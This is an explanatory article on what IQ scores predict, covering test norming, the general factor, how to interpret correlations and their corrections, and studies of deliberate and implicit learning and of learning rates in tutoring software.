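# What IQ scores predict about learning speed, perception, association and original thinking, and where the predictive power stops

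## What an IQ score measures and how to read a correlation

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a score that compares a person's results on a set of mental tests with those of other people of about the same age. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first modern intelligence test in France in 1905, and schools, clinics, armies and employers have used tests derived from it ever since. For more than a century, psychologists have compared the scores with other things people do, such as learning lists of words, passing exams, spotting faint movement, inventing things, earning money and predicting the news. They usually express the strength of the link as a correlation coefficient, written r, which runs from −1 to 1 and, like the score itself, is easy to misread.

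### How a score comes about

The Wechsler scales, a widely used family of tests for children and adults, consist of ten or more short subtests. The test-taker explains what words mean, repeats strings of digits in reverse order, rebuilds printed designs with coloured blocks and copies symbols under a time limit. The points mean little without a comparison, so the publisher first gives the whole test to a large sample that resembles the population and works out the average and the standard deviation (roughly, a person's typical distance from the average) for each age group. These figures are the test's norms.

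If people in their thirties average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 8, then someone of that age who gets 76 points is two standard deviations above average. The IQ scale sets the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so that person's IQ score is 100 + 2 × 15 = 130. Test publishers fit the scores to a bell curve, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115 and about 2% score above 130.

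An IQ score is a position in a ranking. The scale has no true zero, so a person who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person who scores 70. Norms also go out of date. During the twentieth century, people in many countries did better and better on old tests, so a new sample scored against old norms would average well over 100. Publishers therefore reset the average each time they revise a test.

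Some armies and schools use a coarser scale, the stanine (short for "standard nine"). It has nine steps, each half a standard deviation wide except the two at the ends. Stanine 5, the middle step, covers IQs from about 96 to 104 and holds 20% of people. The top and bottom steps hold about 4% each. Stanine 9 begins at an IQ of about 126 and has no upper limit, so researchers who use stanines cannot distinguish an IQ of 128 from one of 150.

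### One matrix item, step by step

Many studies skip the full battery and give a single test, very often Raven's Progressive Matrices, which John C. Raven and Lionel Penrose devised in 1936. Each item is a grid of figures with one missing. Here is an invented item that works in the same way:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | circle, one stripe | square, two stripes | triangle, three stripes |
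| Middle row | square, one stripe | triangle, two stripes | circle, three stripes |
| Bottom row | triangle, one stripe | circle, two stripes | ? |

In the top and middle rows, the number of stripes goes up by one at each step, so the missing figure needs three stripes. The rule for the shapes takes a little longer to find. Every row has one circle, one square and one triangle, in a different order each time, and the bottom row has no square yet. The answer is therefore a square with three stripes. A good test designer will include a square with two stripes and a triangle with three among the options under the grid, to catch people who found only one of the rules. Harder items combine more rules or use rules that are difficult to see, for instance that the third figure contains only the lines that appear in exactly one of the other two.

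"Finding a pattern" here means only finding a rule that the test designer has guaranteed exists. Everything the solver needs is on the page, and outside knowledge hardly helps.

The hardest version in common use, Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, gives people 40 minutes for 36 items, a little over a minute each. Some researchers treat it as a model measure of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. Others think it also draws on spatial ability, memory and perceptual speed. Tatel, Tidler and Ackerman (2022), in *Process differences as a function of test modifications*, pooled 142 studies with 26,848 participants and found that the mix of abilities it measures depends on how researchers run the test. With tighter time limits or fewer items, the test's correlation differed by as much as 0.26 with spatial visualisation and 0.34 with perceptual speed. Researchers who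 are short of time often use a 12-item version, so two studies that both report "Raven's" may not have measured the same thing.

### The general factor

People who do well on matrices also tend to do well on vocabulary, arithmetic and memory for digits, although the tasks seem to have little in common. The English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, attributed this to a single factor that contributes to every test, more to some than to others. Psychologists call it the general factor, or g.

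Suppose that vocabulary correlates 0.8 with g, matrices 0.7, arithmetic 0.6 and digit memory 0.5, and that the four tests share nothing else. The correlation between any two tests must then be the product of their correlations with g. Vocabulary and matrices should correlate 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and arithmetic and digit memory 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Factor analysis, which grew out of Spearman's work, starts with the observed correlations between tests and solves for the correlations with g that best reproduce them.

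One general factor, g, does not reproduce the correlations among tests in real batteries well enough. Two vocabulary tests, for example, correlate more closely than their shared dependence on g would predict, and by the late 1930s it was clear that narrower abilities also had to exist. Current models are hierarchies. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which places g above 17 broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, processing speed and working memory. Six of the 17 are still tentative. The correlations do not establish what g is, because the same table would appear whether one capacity fed every test or each test drew on a large, overlapping sample of many small mental processes.

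The best-known division below g comes from the psychologist Raymond Cattell, who in the 1940s separated fluid intelligence (reasoning ability) from crystallised intelligence (the knowledge and verbal skill a person has built up). Matrices draw on fluid ability and vocabulary on crystallised ability. Cattell's later "investment" theory connects the two by proposing that people use their reasoning ability to learn and keep what they have learned. Fluid reasoning starts to decline after young adulthood, while knowledge keeps growing into late adulthood. Because IQ norms compare people with others their own age, a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old can both have an IQ of 100 with very different strengths.

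### How stable scores are

An IQ score would be of little use for predicting anything years later if people's ranks kept changing. Breit and colleagues pooled 205 longitudinal studies of about 87,000 people who took tests at least twice, and measured rank-order stability, the correlation between earlier and later scores. A whole group can improve or decline without affecting this correlation, as long as its members keep their order. For 20-year-olds retested five years later, stability averaged 0.76 across all abilities and 0.80 for g. Measurement error lowers these figures, and adjusting for it raised the 0.76 average to 0.86.

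Fluid reasoning was less stable than g, by 0.11, and Raven's matrices were less stable than the Wechsler scale for children, by 0.17. Much of both gaps probably comes from differences in reliability, which is how consistently a test ranks people. A long battery of varied tests is more reliable than a short test of one kind.

IQ scores become more stable with age, and preschool children's scores are a poor guide to their later ones. Some testers want a correlation of at least 0.80 between earlier and later scores before using an old score to make a decision about one person, and 0.70 for decisions about groups. Breit and colleagues concede that these cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. For general intelligence, an eight-year-old's score meets the 0.80 standard for almost two years, a twelve-year-old's for about four, and an adult's for about six. Stability drops fastest in the first five years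 after a test and then levels off. In the Scottish Mental Surveys, scores at age 11 had a correlation of 0.67 with scores 59 years later and 0.54 with scores 79 years later.

### What r means

To compute r, a researcher expresses each person's IQ and outcome in standard deviations above or below the average, multiplies the two numbers, and averages the products across everyone. People who are above average on both or below average on both raise r, while people who are above average on one and below average on the other lower it.

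The best straight-line guess at someone's outcome is the correlation, r, times their IQ, with both outcome and IQ measured in standard deviations from average. If a skill correlates 0.3 with IQ, someone with an IQ of 130, which is two standard deviations above average, has an expected skill 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above average. That is better than most people, but much closer to average than their IQ.

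At r = 0.3, someone whose IQ is two standard deviations above average has an expected result 0.6 standard deviations above average. Actual results scatter around the expected one with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), which is 0.95 here. To end up below average, the person would have to fall short of the expected result by more than 0.6 / 0.95 = 0.63 standard deviations of that scatter. On a bell curve this happens about 26% of the time, so the chance of being above average is about 74%. At r = 0.5, the expected result is one standard deviation above average, the scatter is 0.87, and the chance is about 88%.

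Another way to interpret r is to pick two people at random and guess that the one with the higher IQ will also do better on the outcome. This guess is right with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is 60% at r = 0.3 and 67% at r = 0.5, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

| r | Share of variance (r²) | Expected outcome at IQ 130, in standard deviations | Chance of an above-average outcome at IQ 130 | Higher IQ of two people does better |
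|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.2 | 58% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.6 | 74% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.0 | 88% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 1.4 | 98% | 75% |

The second column is the square of r, the share of the differences in the outcome (strictly, of its variance) that IQ predicts. At r = 0.3, the 9% share and the 74% chance describe the same link, though the first sounds very small and the second sounds large.

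All the percentages assume that both measures follow a bell curve and that the relation between them is a straight line. Income and patents are far from a bell curve, because most people have modest incomes and no patents, while a few have very high incomes or many patents. For outcomes like these, r still gives a rough idea of how strong the relation is, but the table's percentages no longer apply.

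### Two corrections and the trouble with them

An observed correlation is often smaller than the one a researcher is really after, and psychologists have two standard formulas for estimating what it would have been. One deals with unreliable measurement. Random error in either measure blurs the link, and Spearman's remedy is to divide by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

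corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome)

Suppose IQ correlates 0.30 with teachers' ratings of pupils, and the test has a reliability of 0.90 and the ratings 0.60. The correlation corrected for measurement error is then 0.30 / √(0.90 × 0.60) = 0.41.

The other formula deals with range restriction. Researchers often study people whom somebody has already selected, such as the students of one university. These students have fairly similar IQs, and within a narrow band of scores IQ cannot account for much. If U is the standard deviation among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those admitted, then

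corrected r = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

If IQ has a standard deviation of 15 among the applicants and 10 among the students, U is 1.5. If IQ also correlates 0.20 with grades among the students, the corrected correlation is 0.30 / √1.05 = 0.29.

Researchers dispute the inputs to the correction, not the algebra, because the applicants' spread often went unrecorded and they have to guess it. If the applicants in the example were already fairly similar, with a standard deviation of 11, U would be 1.1 and the corrected value only 0.22.

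The formula above is for selection on the test itself, and other kinds of selection can reduce the spread of scores much less. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) calculate that when an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 60% of that among all applicants. If the employer hires on something else, such as an interview that correlates 0.5 or less with the test, at least 90% of the spread remains unless the hiring is extremely selective. Many earlier reviews had applied large corrections regardless of how people had been selected. Sackett and colleagues lowered the usual estimates of how well hiring methods predict job performance by 0.10 to 0.20, a revision that other specialists contest.

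Jané (2023), in *Artifact Corrections for Effect Sizes*, points out that correcting both measures for error makes sense when estimating how closely two traits are related, but not when using a test to predict something, because the user will have only the actual, error-prone test scores. In the teachers' example, someone using the test for prediction would correct only for the unreliable ratings and get 0.39.

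Corrections also increase the standard error along with the estimate. If the observed 0.30 had a standard error of 0.10, the corrected 0.41 has one of about 0.14. Multiple corrections compound. Brown, Oswald and Converse (2017), in *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction*, give an example in which selection has halved the spread of test scores and the outcome has a reliability of 0.60. Correcting for both raises an observed correlation of 0.30 to 0.64. A reader who finds a correlation of 0.6 in this literature should check whether it is an observed or a corrected value.

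### Groups, single people and causes

A correlation of 0.3 is a good basis for predicting the average of a group. If 100 people have an IQ of 130, their average on the outcome will be about 0.6 standard deviations above the general average, give or take 0.1, because individual luck mostly cancels out. A university that admits thousands of students can rely on this, but a single applicant with an IQ of 130 still has a 26% chance of a below-average result.

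Mõttus (2022), in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, sorts people into a low, a middle and a high third on each measure. A blind guess at a person's third is right 33.3% of the time. At r = 0.25, a person in the top third on one measure has a 43.6% chance of being in the top third on the other and a 23.6% chance of being in the bottom third. At r = 0.5 the chances are 54.9% and 14.0%. So at r = 0.25, most people in the top third on one measure are not in the top third on the other. The percentages in the table are higher because they are for being above average, which is more likely than being in the top third. For people in the middle third, the score is almost useless. At r = 0.25 they land in the middle third of the outcome 34.3% of the time, one percentage point better than a blind guess.

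Gardner and Neufeld (2013), in *What the Correlation Coefficient Really Tells Us About the Individual*, did the same with tenths and found that most of the gain from a higher correlation is at the extremes. At r = 0.5, a person in the top tenth on one measure has a 32% chance of being in the top tenth on the other, compared with 10% by chance. Even at r = 0.9, which hardly any two different human abilities reach, 14% of those in the top half on one measure are in the bottom half on the other.

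Weak correlations can still matter when enough people are involved. Mõttus takes the correlation of about 0.05 between conscientiousness and health and imagines a cheap programme for a million people low in conscientiousness that raises a tenth of them to a medium level. Nearly 2,000 people would move out of the least healthy third. Mõttus acknowledges that this calculation also assumes that conscientiousness causes better health.

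As Gardner and Neufeld note, a correlation between two measures is the same whether the first influences the second, the second influences the first, or something else influences both. All three are possible with IQ. Quick learners may stay in school longer. Schooling also seems to raise cognitive ability, and Breit and colleagues see strong evidence that it does. A childhood illness or a comfortable home could affect both IQ and schooling. An admissions officer who only wants to forecast grades doesn't need to know what causes the correlation, but someone who hopes to improve people's lives by raising their scores does, because the usual difference in outcomes between two people 15 IQ points apart may not be the change one person would see after gaining 15 points. People who practise matrix items get better at them, but a correlation between matrix scores and salary is no reason to expect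 their pay to rise too.

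## Learning word pairs and hidden sequences in the laboratory

People with higher IQs memorise pairs of words faster, but the link with IQ is weak or absent when people pick up a hidden pattern without trying to. Binet and Simon designed their test partly to find out how well pupils could learn, yet for decades the laboratory evidence seemed to show that high scorers did not learn faster. In papers of 1938 and 1946, the American psychologist Herbert Woodrow reported that the amount people improve with practice hardly correlates with their intelligence. Later studies, which used other tasks and other ways of scoring, found the link between IQ and learning word pairs.

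### Woodrow's practice experiment

In *The Relation Between Abilities and Improvement with Practice*, Woodrow (1938) had 56 people practise seven tasks for 39 days. They added rows of numbers, solved anagrams, replaced letters with digits from a key, reproduced patterns of spots from memory, estimated lengths, drew five-line "gates" at speed, and crossed out certain vowels in lines of letters. Most of them got much better. The average score rose from 47 to 86 for adding and from 34 to 51 for anagrams.

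Woodrow then subtracted each person's initial score from the final one and correlated these gains with scores on four intelligence tests. The average correlation was negligible for six of the seven tasks and 0.38 for the other, crossing out vowels.

Gain scores have a weakness that could produce such a result by itself. Any test score is partly lasting ability and partly random error. Subtracting one score from another cancels much of the ability, because the same person had it on both days, but the two errors don't cancel. If the initial and final scores are equally spread out and correlate r with each other, then

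reliability of the gain = (average reliability of the two scores − r) / (1 − r)

If two scores each have a reliability of 0.80 and correlate 0.70, the gain from one to the other has a reliability of only 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33. A true correlation of 0.40 between gain and IQ would then show up as about 0.23.

Woodrow took care to reduce this problem by averaging each initial and final score over several days, and the reliabilities of these scores averaged 0.94. With the same r of 0.70, the formula now gives the gain a reliability of 0.80, so noise cannot be the main reason for the missing correlations.

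A better explanation lies in the subtraction itself. With equal spreads again,

correlation of gain with IQ = (IQ's correlation with the final score − its correlation with the initial score) / √(2 × (1 − r))

If IQ correlates 0.40 with both the initial and the final score, the numerator is zero. People with higher IQs start ahead and finish ahead by the same margin, so IQ doesn't correlate with the gain. Woodrow made the same point with the anagrams, where one underlying ability correlated 0.95 with initial scores and 0.74 with final scores, but −0.07 with gains.

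Woodrow warned that a rise from 90 to 95 may take more improvement than a rise from 40 to 45, although both count as five points. For most tasks, the "initial" score was the average of the first five days, so it included whatever people learned in that time. Anyone who improved quickly and then levelled off would have a small gain. The experiment is decent evidence that IQ does not predict who will improve most at drills like these over several weeks, but much weaker evidence about how fast people take in something new.

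### Pairs and triplets of words

Researchers can avoid the subtraction by giving people material that nobody knows beforehand, so the amount a person remembers is the amount learned. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues did this with 169 pupils aged 16 to 18 at a selective college in Cambridge, England (*Associative learning predicts intelligence above and beyond working memory and processing speed*, 2009). Associative learning here means deliberately memorising which items go together.

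In the easier task, the pupils saw 30 pairs of words. The first word of each pair appeared alone for at most 2.5 seconds, and then its partner joined it for at most another 2.5. After seeing all 30 pairs, the pupils took a test in which they saw each first word, typed its partner and then saw the correct answer. They studied the pairs and took the test four times.

The harder task, three-term learning, had ten starting words, each leading to three others depending on which key the pupil pressed. With LAB on the screen, pressing A brought up PUN, B brought up TRY and C brought up EGG. In the test, the pupil saw LAB and one of the three letters and had to type the right word. There were 30 associations to learn, as in the simple task, but they were easier to confuse because three of them shared each starting word. By the fourth test the pupils got about 19 right on average, compared with 26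 in the simple task.

Scores on the first test correlated only 0.19 with g in both tasks, compared with 0.27 to 0.34 on later tests. Kaufman and colleagues left the first test out of their main analysis because it was probably too hard to distinguish reliably between pupils. They then estimated each ability from what several measures of it had in common, which removes most of the random error. Estimated this way, associative learning correlated 0.45 with g. That figure is comparable to other correlations corrected for random error, but not to raw ones. The raw correlations between the two learning tasks and the three reasoning tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.35.

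The correlation might have arisen only because learning and reasoning both depend on something simpler, such as working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) or processing speed. The researchers measured working memory by having pupils solve small sums while trying to remember a word that followed each sum. They measured speed with three short timed tests, such as crossing out the highest number in each row. Associative learning correlated only weakly with working memory (0.22) and speed (0.17), and it still predicted g after the researchers had taken both into account. Together, the three abilities accounted for 40% of the variance in g.

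The size of learning's own contribution is less certain, because the study had two learning tasks but only one working memory task. A fuller measure of working memory might have accounted for some of learning's share. The researchers found the same pattern when they reran the analysis with each learning task alone. They also point out that a fuller measure of learning might have reduced working memory's share.

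In 2008 Elaine Tamez, Joel Myerson and Sandra Hale gave people the three-term task, a working memory test and Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. As Kaufman and colleagues summarise it, three-term learning predicted the matrix scores even after controlling for working memory, but working memory did not predict them after controlling for learning. Their later paper, *Contributions of associative learning to age and individual differences in fluid intelligence*, studied adults aged 30 to 80. It found an adequate fit for a model in which ageing slows people down, slowness reduces working memory, poorer working memory hampers learning, and poorer learning lowers reasoning scores. That order is plausible, but the fit does not prove it, because models with a different causal order can often fit the same correlations.

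Kaufman and colleagues suspect that early studies found so little because the learning tasks were too easy to involve much reasoning. Their own results support this only in part. The three-term task correlated more strongly with verbal reasoning than the simple pairs did (0.35 against 0.23), but the two tasks correlated almost equally with Raven's matrices (0.32 and 0.31).

### Learning efficiency

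Word pairs can also be used to test whether quick learners forget quickly. In *Learning Efficiency*, Zerr, Berg and colleagues (2018) used 45 Lithuanian words with their English translations, because hardly any American participant would know Lithuanian. People saw each pair once, for about four seconds. Then they saw each Lithuanian word alone, tried to recall the English one and saw the right answer. Any word they got right dropped out of the next test, and testing continued until they had recalled every word once. They then saw the full list once more and took a final test after a delay.

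Some people learned the word pairs in four tests and others needed more than 20. The faster learners also remembered more on the final test, although they had spent less time with the words. Among 92 adults who took that test about two days later, the number of tests needed correlated −0.71 with the final score. Zerr and colleagues therefore averaged the score on the first test, the number of tests needed and the final score into one measure of learning efficiency.

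Among people who learn under the same conditions, the slower learners tend to remember less. This seems at odds with a common finding in memory research, that making learning slower and harder tends to help people retain what they learn. *Individual differences in learning efficiency* (2019) explains that this finding applies to comparisons between groups who learn under different conditions.

The 92 adults had an average IQ of 115.5, with a standard deviation of 14, so the range of scores was only slightly restricted. Learning efficiency correlated 0.43 with IQ. If two people were picked at random from such a group, the one with the higher IQ would be the more efficient learner about 64% of the time. IQ correlated 0.40 with scores on the first test and 0.27 with scores on the final test two days later, so it predicted initial learning better than retention.

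A composite of processing speed tests predicted learning efficiency better than IQ did, with a correlation of 0.44, and a standard memory test correlated 0.43. Together, the three measures accounted for a third of the variance in learning efficiency. Zerr and colleagues attributed 38% of that third to processing speed, 35% to the memory test and 27% to IQ. The other two thirds was not all chance, because when 46 of the participants learned a new list about three years later, their efficiency scores on the two occasions correlated 0.70. Learning efficiency is evidently a fairly lasting trait, and an IQ score captures only part of it.

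### Whether learning and reasoning improve each other

None of these studies tracked both learning and reasoning over several years, so they cannot show whether good reasoning speeds up learning or years of learning improve reasoning. Under Cattell's investment theory, the first is more likely. In *More than correlates* (2026), Xuezhu Ren and three colleagues in China looked for both effects by testing 160 fourth-graders three times, a year apart.

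Petrova (2026) reports in *Longitudinal study links associative learning gains to later improvements in fluid intelligence* that the children learned chains linking an abstract figure to a letter and that letter to a second figure, and then had to pick the correct three-part chain from several options. In the reasoning tasks, they completed matrix patterns and found the item that broke the rule in a series of numbers or letters.

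The statistical model gave each child a personal baseline. The researchers then tested whether a child who did better than that baseline at learning in one year also did better than expected at reasoning in the next, and whether better reasoning likewise predicted better learning. Both were true, and neither link was clearly stronger. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for initial working memory and processing speed.

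But a departure from one's own baseline is a kind of difference score, and it shares some of the problems of Woodrow's gains. Petrova notes that some of the tasks had low reliability in the first year. The sample was also small. The most serious objection is to the model. *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, a comment on the study, fitted alternative models to simulated data that resembled the children's. Depending on the model, doing well on one ability seemed to raise the other later, lower it, or make no difference. The study is therefore weak evidence of cause and effect, but it does support the simpler finding that children who learn associations well also tend to reason well, which matches the results for teenagers and adults.

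### Learning a sequence without knowing it

People also learn things that nobody has asked them to learn. A child, for example, absorbs the grammar of a first language long before anyone explains a rule. Psychologists call this implicit learning, or statistical learning when they focus on how people learn which things tend to follow which. One of the most widely used measures is the serial reaction time task.

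Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit learning as an ability*, gave one version to 153 pupils at the Cambridge college, many of whom had also taken part in the word-pair study. A signal appeared at one of four positions on a screen, and the pupil pressed the matching key as fast as possible, 960 times after a practice block. The pupils did not know that the positions mostly followed a repeating series of twelve:

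1–2–1–4–3–2–4–1–3–4–2–3

On 15% of trials, the next position came from a different series. After position 1 and then 2, for example, the next was usually 1 but sometimes 4. The two series contain every position and every move from one position to another equally often, so the pupil's brain has to keep track of the last two positions to predict the next.

A pupil who responds faster on the usual trials than on the unusual ones has learned something about the series. The pupils as a group clearly had learned something, though in interviews afterwards none of them had noticed how the positions depended on one another. The same pupils had also done the word-pair and three-term tasks, so their deliberate and implicit learning can be compared.

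| Correlation with | Deliberate learning of word pairs and triplets | Implicit learning of the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| General factor (g) | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Working memory | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Processing speed | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The 0.16 correlation was not statistically significant, and it seems to have come mostly from verbal analogies, one of the three reasoning tests. The two kinds of learning correlated only 0.08 with each other. The sequence scores still correlated modestly with the pupils' French exam results, even after the researchers controlled for g and the other abilities.

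Older studies had found much the same. Karpicke and Pisoni (2004) describe two, one with children and one with people aged 18 to 77, in which IQ correlated with an explicit task but not with an implicit one. According to Kaufman and colleagues, Gebauer and Mackintosh (2007) gave people the same tasks with or without an instruction to look for the underlying rule, and task scores correlated more strongly with intelligence when people were looking for it. Because the material was the same and only the deliberate search differed, this suggests that IQ helps mainly when people know there is something to find.

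### Whether implicit tasks measure anything stable

The implicit tasks may be too noisy to correlate with anything. On the serial reaction time task, the standard score is the difference between a person's average reaction times on the usual and unusual trials. Both averages depend heavily on how fast the person generally is, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the stable differences between people, as it did with gains from practice. Kaufman and colleagues found a reliability of only 0.33 for this score. They instead counted how many of the last six blocks showed a pupil's advantage on the usual trials to be at least as large as the group's average advantage, which raised the reliability to 0.44.

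Dividing 0.16 by the square root of 0.44 gives a corrected correlation with g of about 0.24, still only a little over half the figure for word pairs. But with such low reliability and 153 pupils, the true value could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.5, so it remains unclear whether implicit learning is less closely related to g than deliberate learning is.

Scores from a single session also make the serial reaction time task look more reliable than it is. Oliveira, Hayiou-Thomas and Henderson (2023), in *The reliability of the serial reaction time task*, pooled data on 719 people and found a reliability of 0.66 between two halves of one session, but a correlation below 0.40 between sessions. Their follow-up, *Reliability of the serial reaction time task* (2024), added a third session. The correlation rose from 0.42 between the first two sessions to 0.60 between the last two, but the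 increase was not statistically significant.

The link between sequence learning and intelligence may depend on how learning is scored. Urry, Burns and Baetu (2015), in *Accuracy-based measures provide a better measure of sequence learning*, tested 99 adults and found that differences in reaction time were generally unrelated to fluid ability. They doubt that these differences measure learning properly, partly because someone who already responds very fast has little room to speed up. Two other measures, a ratio of reaction times and the accuracy with which people predicted the next position, were related to fluid ability. But asking people to predict probably encourages them to reason about the sequence, so the task is no longer purely implicit.

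Han, Thompson and Reber (2025), in *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning*, suggest that the low reliability may instead arise because people hardly differ in implicit learning. In their game, circles fall down a screen and the player presses a key as each circle crosses its target. The circles follow a hidden series of twelve, and the game adjusts its speed to keep each player at roughly 80% correct. The learning score is accuracy on the practised series minus accuracy on new ones. In four experiments, the researchers gave each person between two and twelve fresh series.

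The groups learned every time, but the people who learned most from one series were no better than others on the next. Some people were consistently faster at the game than others, so the players were not simply careless. The learning score also did not correlate with working memory or processing speed. Han and colleagues suggest that practice reorganises the brain at about the same rate in everyone. But their learning score is again a difference between two similar numbers, and a noisy measure would produce the same results even if people really did differ in how much they learned.

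There is some evidence that people differ consistently in implicit learning. The British Psychological Society's *Implicit learning ability varies between individuals* describes a study in which people who did well on most of the implicit tasks in one session also did well in another, but their scores had no relation to IQ or working memory. Because scores were consistent across sessions, noise alone cannot easily explain the missing correlation. Han and colleagues object that earlier retest studies measured again what people had already learned, when a test of learning ability needs new material each time. Their objection concerns whether implicit learning is a lasting trait, and it is not evidence of a correlation with IQ.

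## Learning rates in school and in tutoring software

People with higher IQs memorise word pairs faster, and school looks like a much larger version of that task. An ability test at age 11 predicts exam results at 16 very well. But researchers who counted practice attempts in tutoring software found that students started at very different levels and then improved at almost the same rate. If everyone learns at about the same speed, it is odd that a test score predicts exam results five years later.

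### Ability at 11 and exams at 16

Deary, Strand and colleagues (2007), in *Intelligence and educational achievement*, followed more than 70,000 English children who took the Cognitive Abilities Test at 11 and sat GCSEs, the national exams in separate school subjects, at 16. The researchers estimated g from the ability test and a second factor from what the exam grades in 25 subjects had in common. The two factors correlated 0.81, which is higher than a raw correlation would be, as with the factor correlations in the word-pair study.

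g accounted for 58.6% of the variance in mathematics, 48% in English and 18.1% in art and design, which correspond to correlations of about 0.77, 0.69 and 0.43.

Earning five or more GCSEs at grades A* to C was an important threshold for English pupils at the time. Of the children with average g at age 11, 58% reached it, compared with 91% of those one standard deviation higher (equivalent to an IQ of 115) and 16% of those one standard deviation lower (an IQ of 85).

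Girls and boys had the same average g, but girls did better in every subject except physics, and 61% of girls reached the threshold, compared with 50% of boys. Deary and colleagues found that girls' better verbal ability did not explain the difference. Evidently the sexes also differ in something that affects exam results but that g does not measure.

The 0.81 correlation doesn't show how the high scorers got ahead. They may have learned more from each lesson between 11 and 16, or they may have known more at 11 and kept their lead.

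### Counting practice attempts

Ken Koedinger, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out to find fast learners and study what they did differently. *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.3 million observations from 27 datasets. The observations came from nearly 7,000 people, from elementary school to college, who had used tutoring systems, online courses or educational games to practise mathematics, science or a language.

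The analysis divides each course into small skills that a single exercise can test, such as using "the" before the name of an ocean but not before the name of a lake. For each student and each skill, the software recorded every attempt in order and whether the first answer was right. Students who made a mistake got feedback or further instruction before they went on.

The researchers modelled the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of getting it right. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 80% has log-odds of 1.39. On this scale a gain of 0.1 is worth 2.5 percentage points at 50% but only about 0.9 points at 90%, which allows for the fact that the last few errors are the hardest to remove. The model is

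log-odds of a correct answer = student's starting level + ease of the skill + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

The learning rate is the sum of an average rate, a deviation for the student and a deviation for the skill. If some students learn faster than others, the student deviations should vary.

Two hypothetical students both gain 0.09 log-odds of a correct answer per attempt, but one starts at 75% correct and the other at 55%.

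| Earlier attempts | Strong starter | Weak starter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 55% |
| 5 | 82% | 66% |
| 10 | 88% | 75% |
| 13 | 91% | 80% |

The weak starter needs ten attempts to reach the level where the strong starter began. Koedinger and colleagues counted 80% as mastery, which the strong starter reaches after three or four attempts and the weak starter after about 13.

These made-up students are close to the real ones. The typical student began at about 65% correct and gained about 0.09 log-odds per attempt. A student at the 25th percentile for starting level needed about 13 attempts to reach mastery, and one at the 75th percentile needed about four. For learning rate, students at the same percentiles needed eight and seven attempts. In an interview with The Hechinger Report, Koedinger compared this to watching a marathon with staggered starts, where the first person to finish may only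 have started earlier.

The small spread between students is not simply due to the model missing differences. Learning rates varied far more between skills than between students, and when the researchers simulated data with larger differences between students, the model recovered them. Letting the rate vary by student improved the fit in 21 of the 27 datasets, so students did differ, but only slightly.

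The study didn't include an IQ test, so it doesn't show whether the students who started at 75% were the ones with high IQs, or whether the small differences in learning rate were related to IQ. Its results are consistent with the English exam results. If IQ affects how well students start each new topic, and every student does the same number of exercises before the class moves on, high scorers would finish every topic ahead even if all students gained the same amount per exercise. Woodrow's practice experiment showed a similar pattern on the anagrams, where ability predicted people's starting and final scores but not how much they gained.

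Koedinger is more hopeful. In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, he attributes achievement gaps to differences in learning opportunities and expects better access to practice to narrow them. The paper itself goes as far as saying that any learner will master advanced calculus given good conditions and enough practice.

### Replications

The result has held up in several other datasets. A 2024 replication used records from more than 15,000 students who practised mathematics with MATHia, a tutoring system used in American schools. The students again differed a lot in starting level but little in learning rate.

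*Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, an analysis of more than 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course at American two-year colleges, comes closer to the question of ability. Students with weaker preparation in mathematics tend to do worse in college chemistry. In these data they started lower on topics that needed a lot of mathematics, but they learned at nearly the same rate as better-prepared students. Preparation in mathematics correlates with IQ, but it also depends on which courses someone has taken, so it is only a rough stand-in for IQ.

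Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, looked at 7,161 users of their company's study app, which generates exercises from material that students upload. A user at the 25th percentile for starting level needed about 12 attempts to reach 80%, and one at the 75th percentile needed about three. A user at the 25th percentile for learning rate needed 8.3 attempts, and one at the 75th needed 7.0.

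These replications use the same kind of model as the original and also rely on records of people using software, so they would share any flaw in that design.

### What the starting level contains

In most of these datasets, a student's starting level includes what they had already learned from the course, because students typically used the software after a lesson or a reading assignment. Skycak argues in *Critique of Paper* that the analysis in effect assumes this learning to be negligible. One student may grasp a new method from a single demonstration and begin at 75%, while another with the same background half-understands it and begins at 55%. If both then gain about 0.09 log-odds per question, the model gives them the same learning rate, although the first needs about four questions to reach 80% and the second about 13.

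The laboratory study by Zerr and colleagues supports this. IQ predicted how many unfamiliar Lithuanian words people could translate after seeing them once. Koedinger's model would have counted those scores as starting level.

Skycak also describes a class of accelerated eighth-graders who worked through about 4,000 calculus problems and averaged 3.6 out of 5 on the national Advanced Placement exam. A gifted pupil whom Skycak mentored did about 400 problems and got a 5. But the pupil had also spent an hour a week for three years talking about mathematics with Skycak. That is a lot of prior exposure, the factor Koedinger's explanation relies on.

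A related worry is that the software may divide the material into steps so small that nearly everyone can manage them, which gives fast learners no chance to take larger ones. Skycak compares this to feeding everybody with the same small spoon. Students would then progress at similar rates per exercise even if some could have skipped half the exercises.

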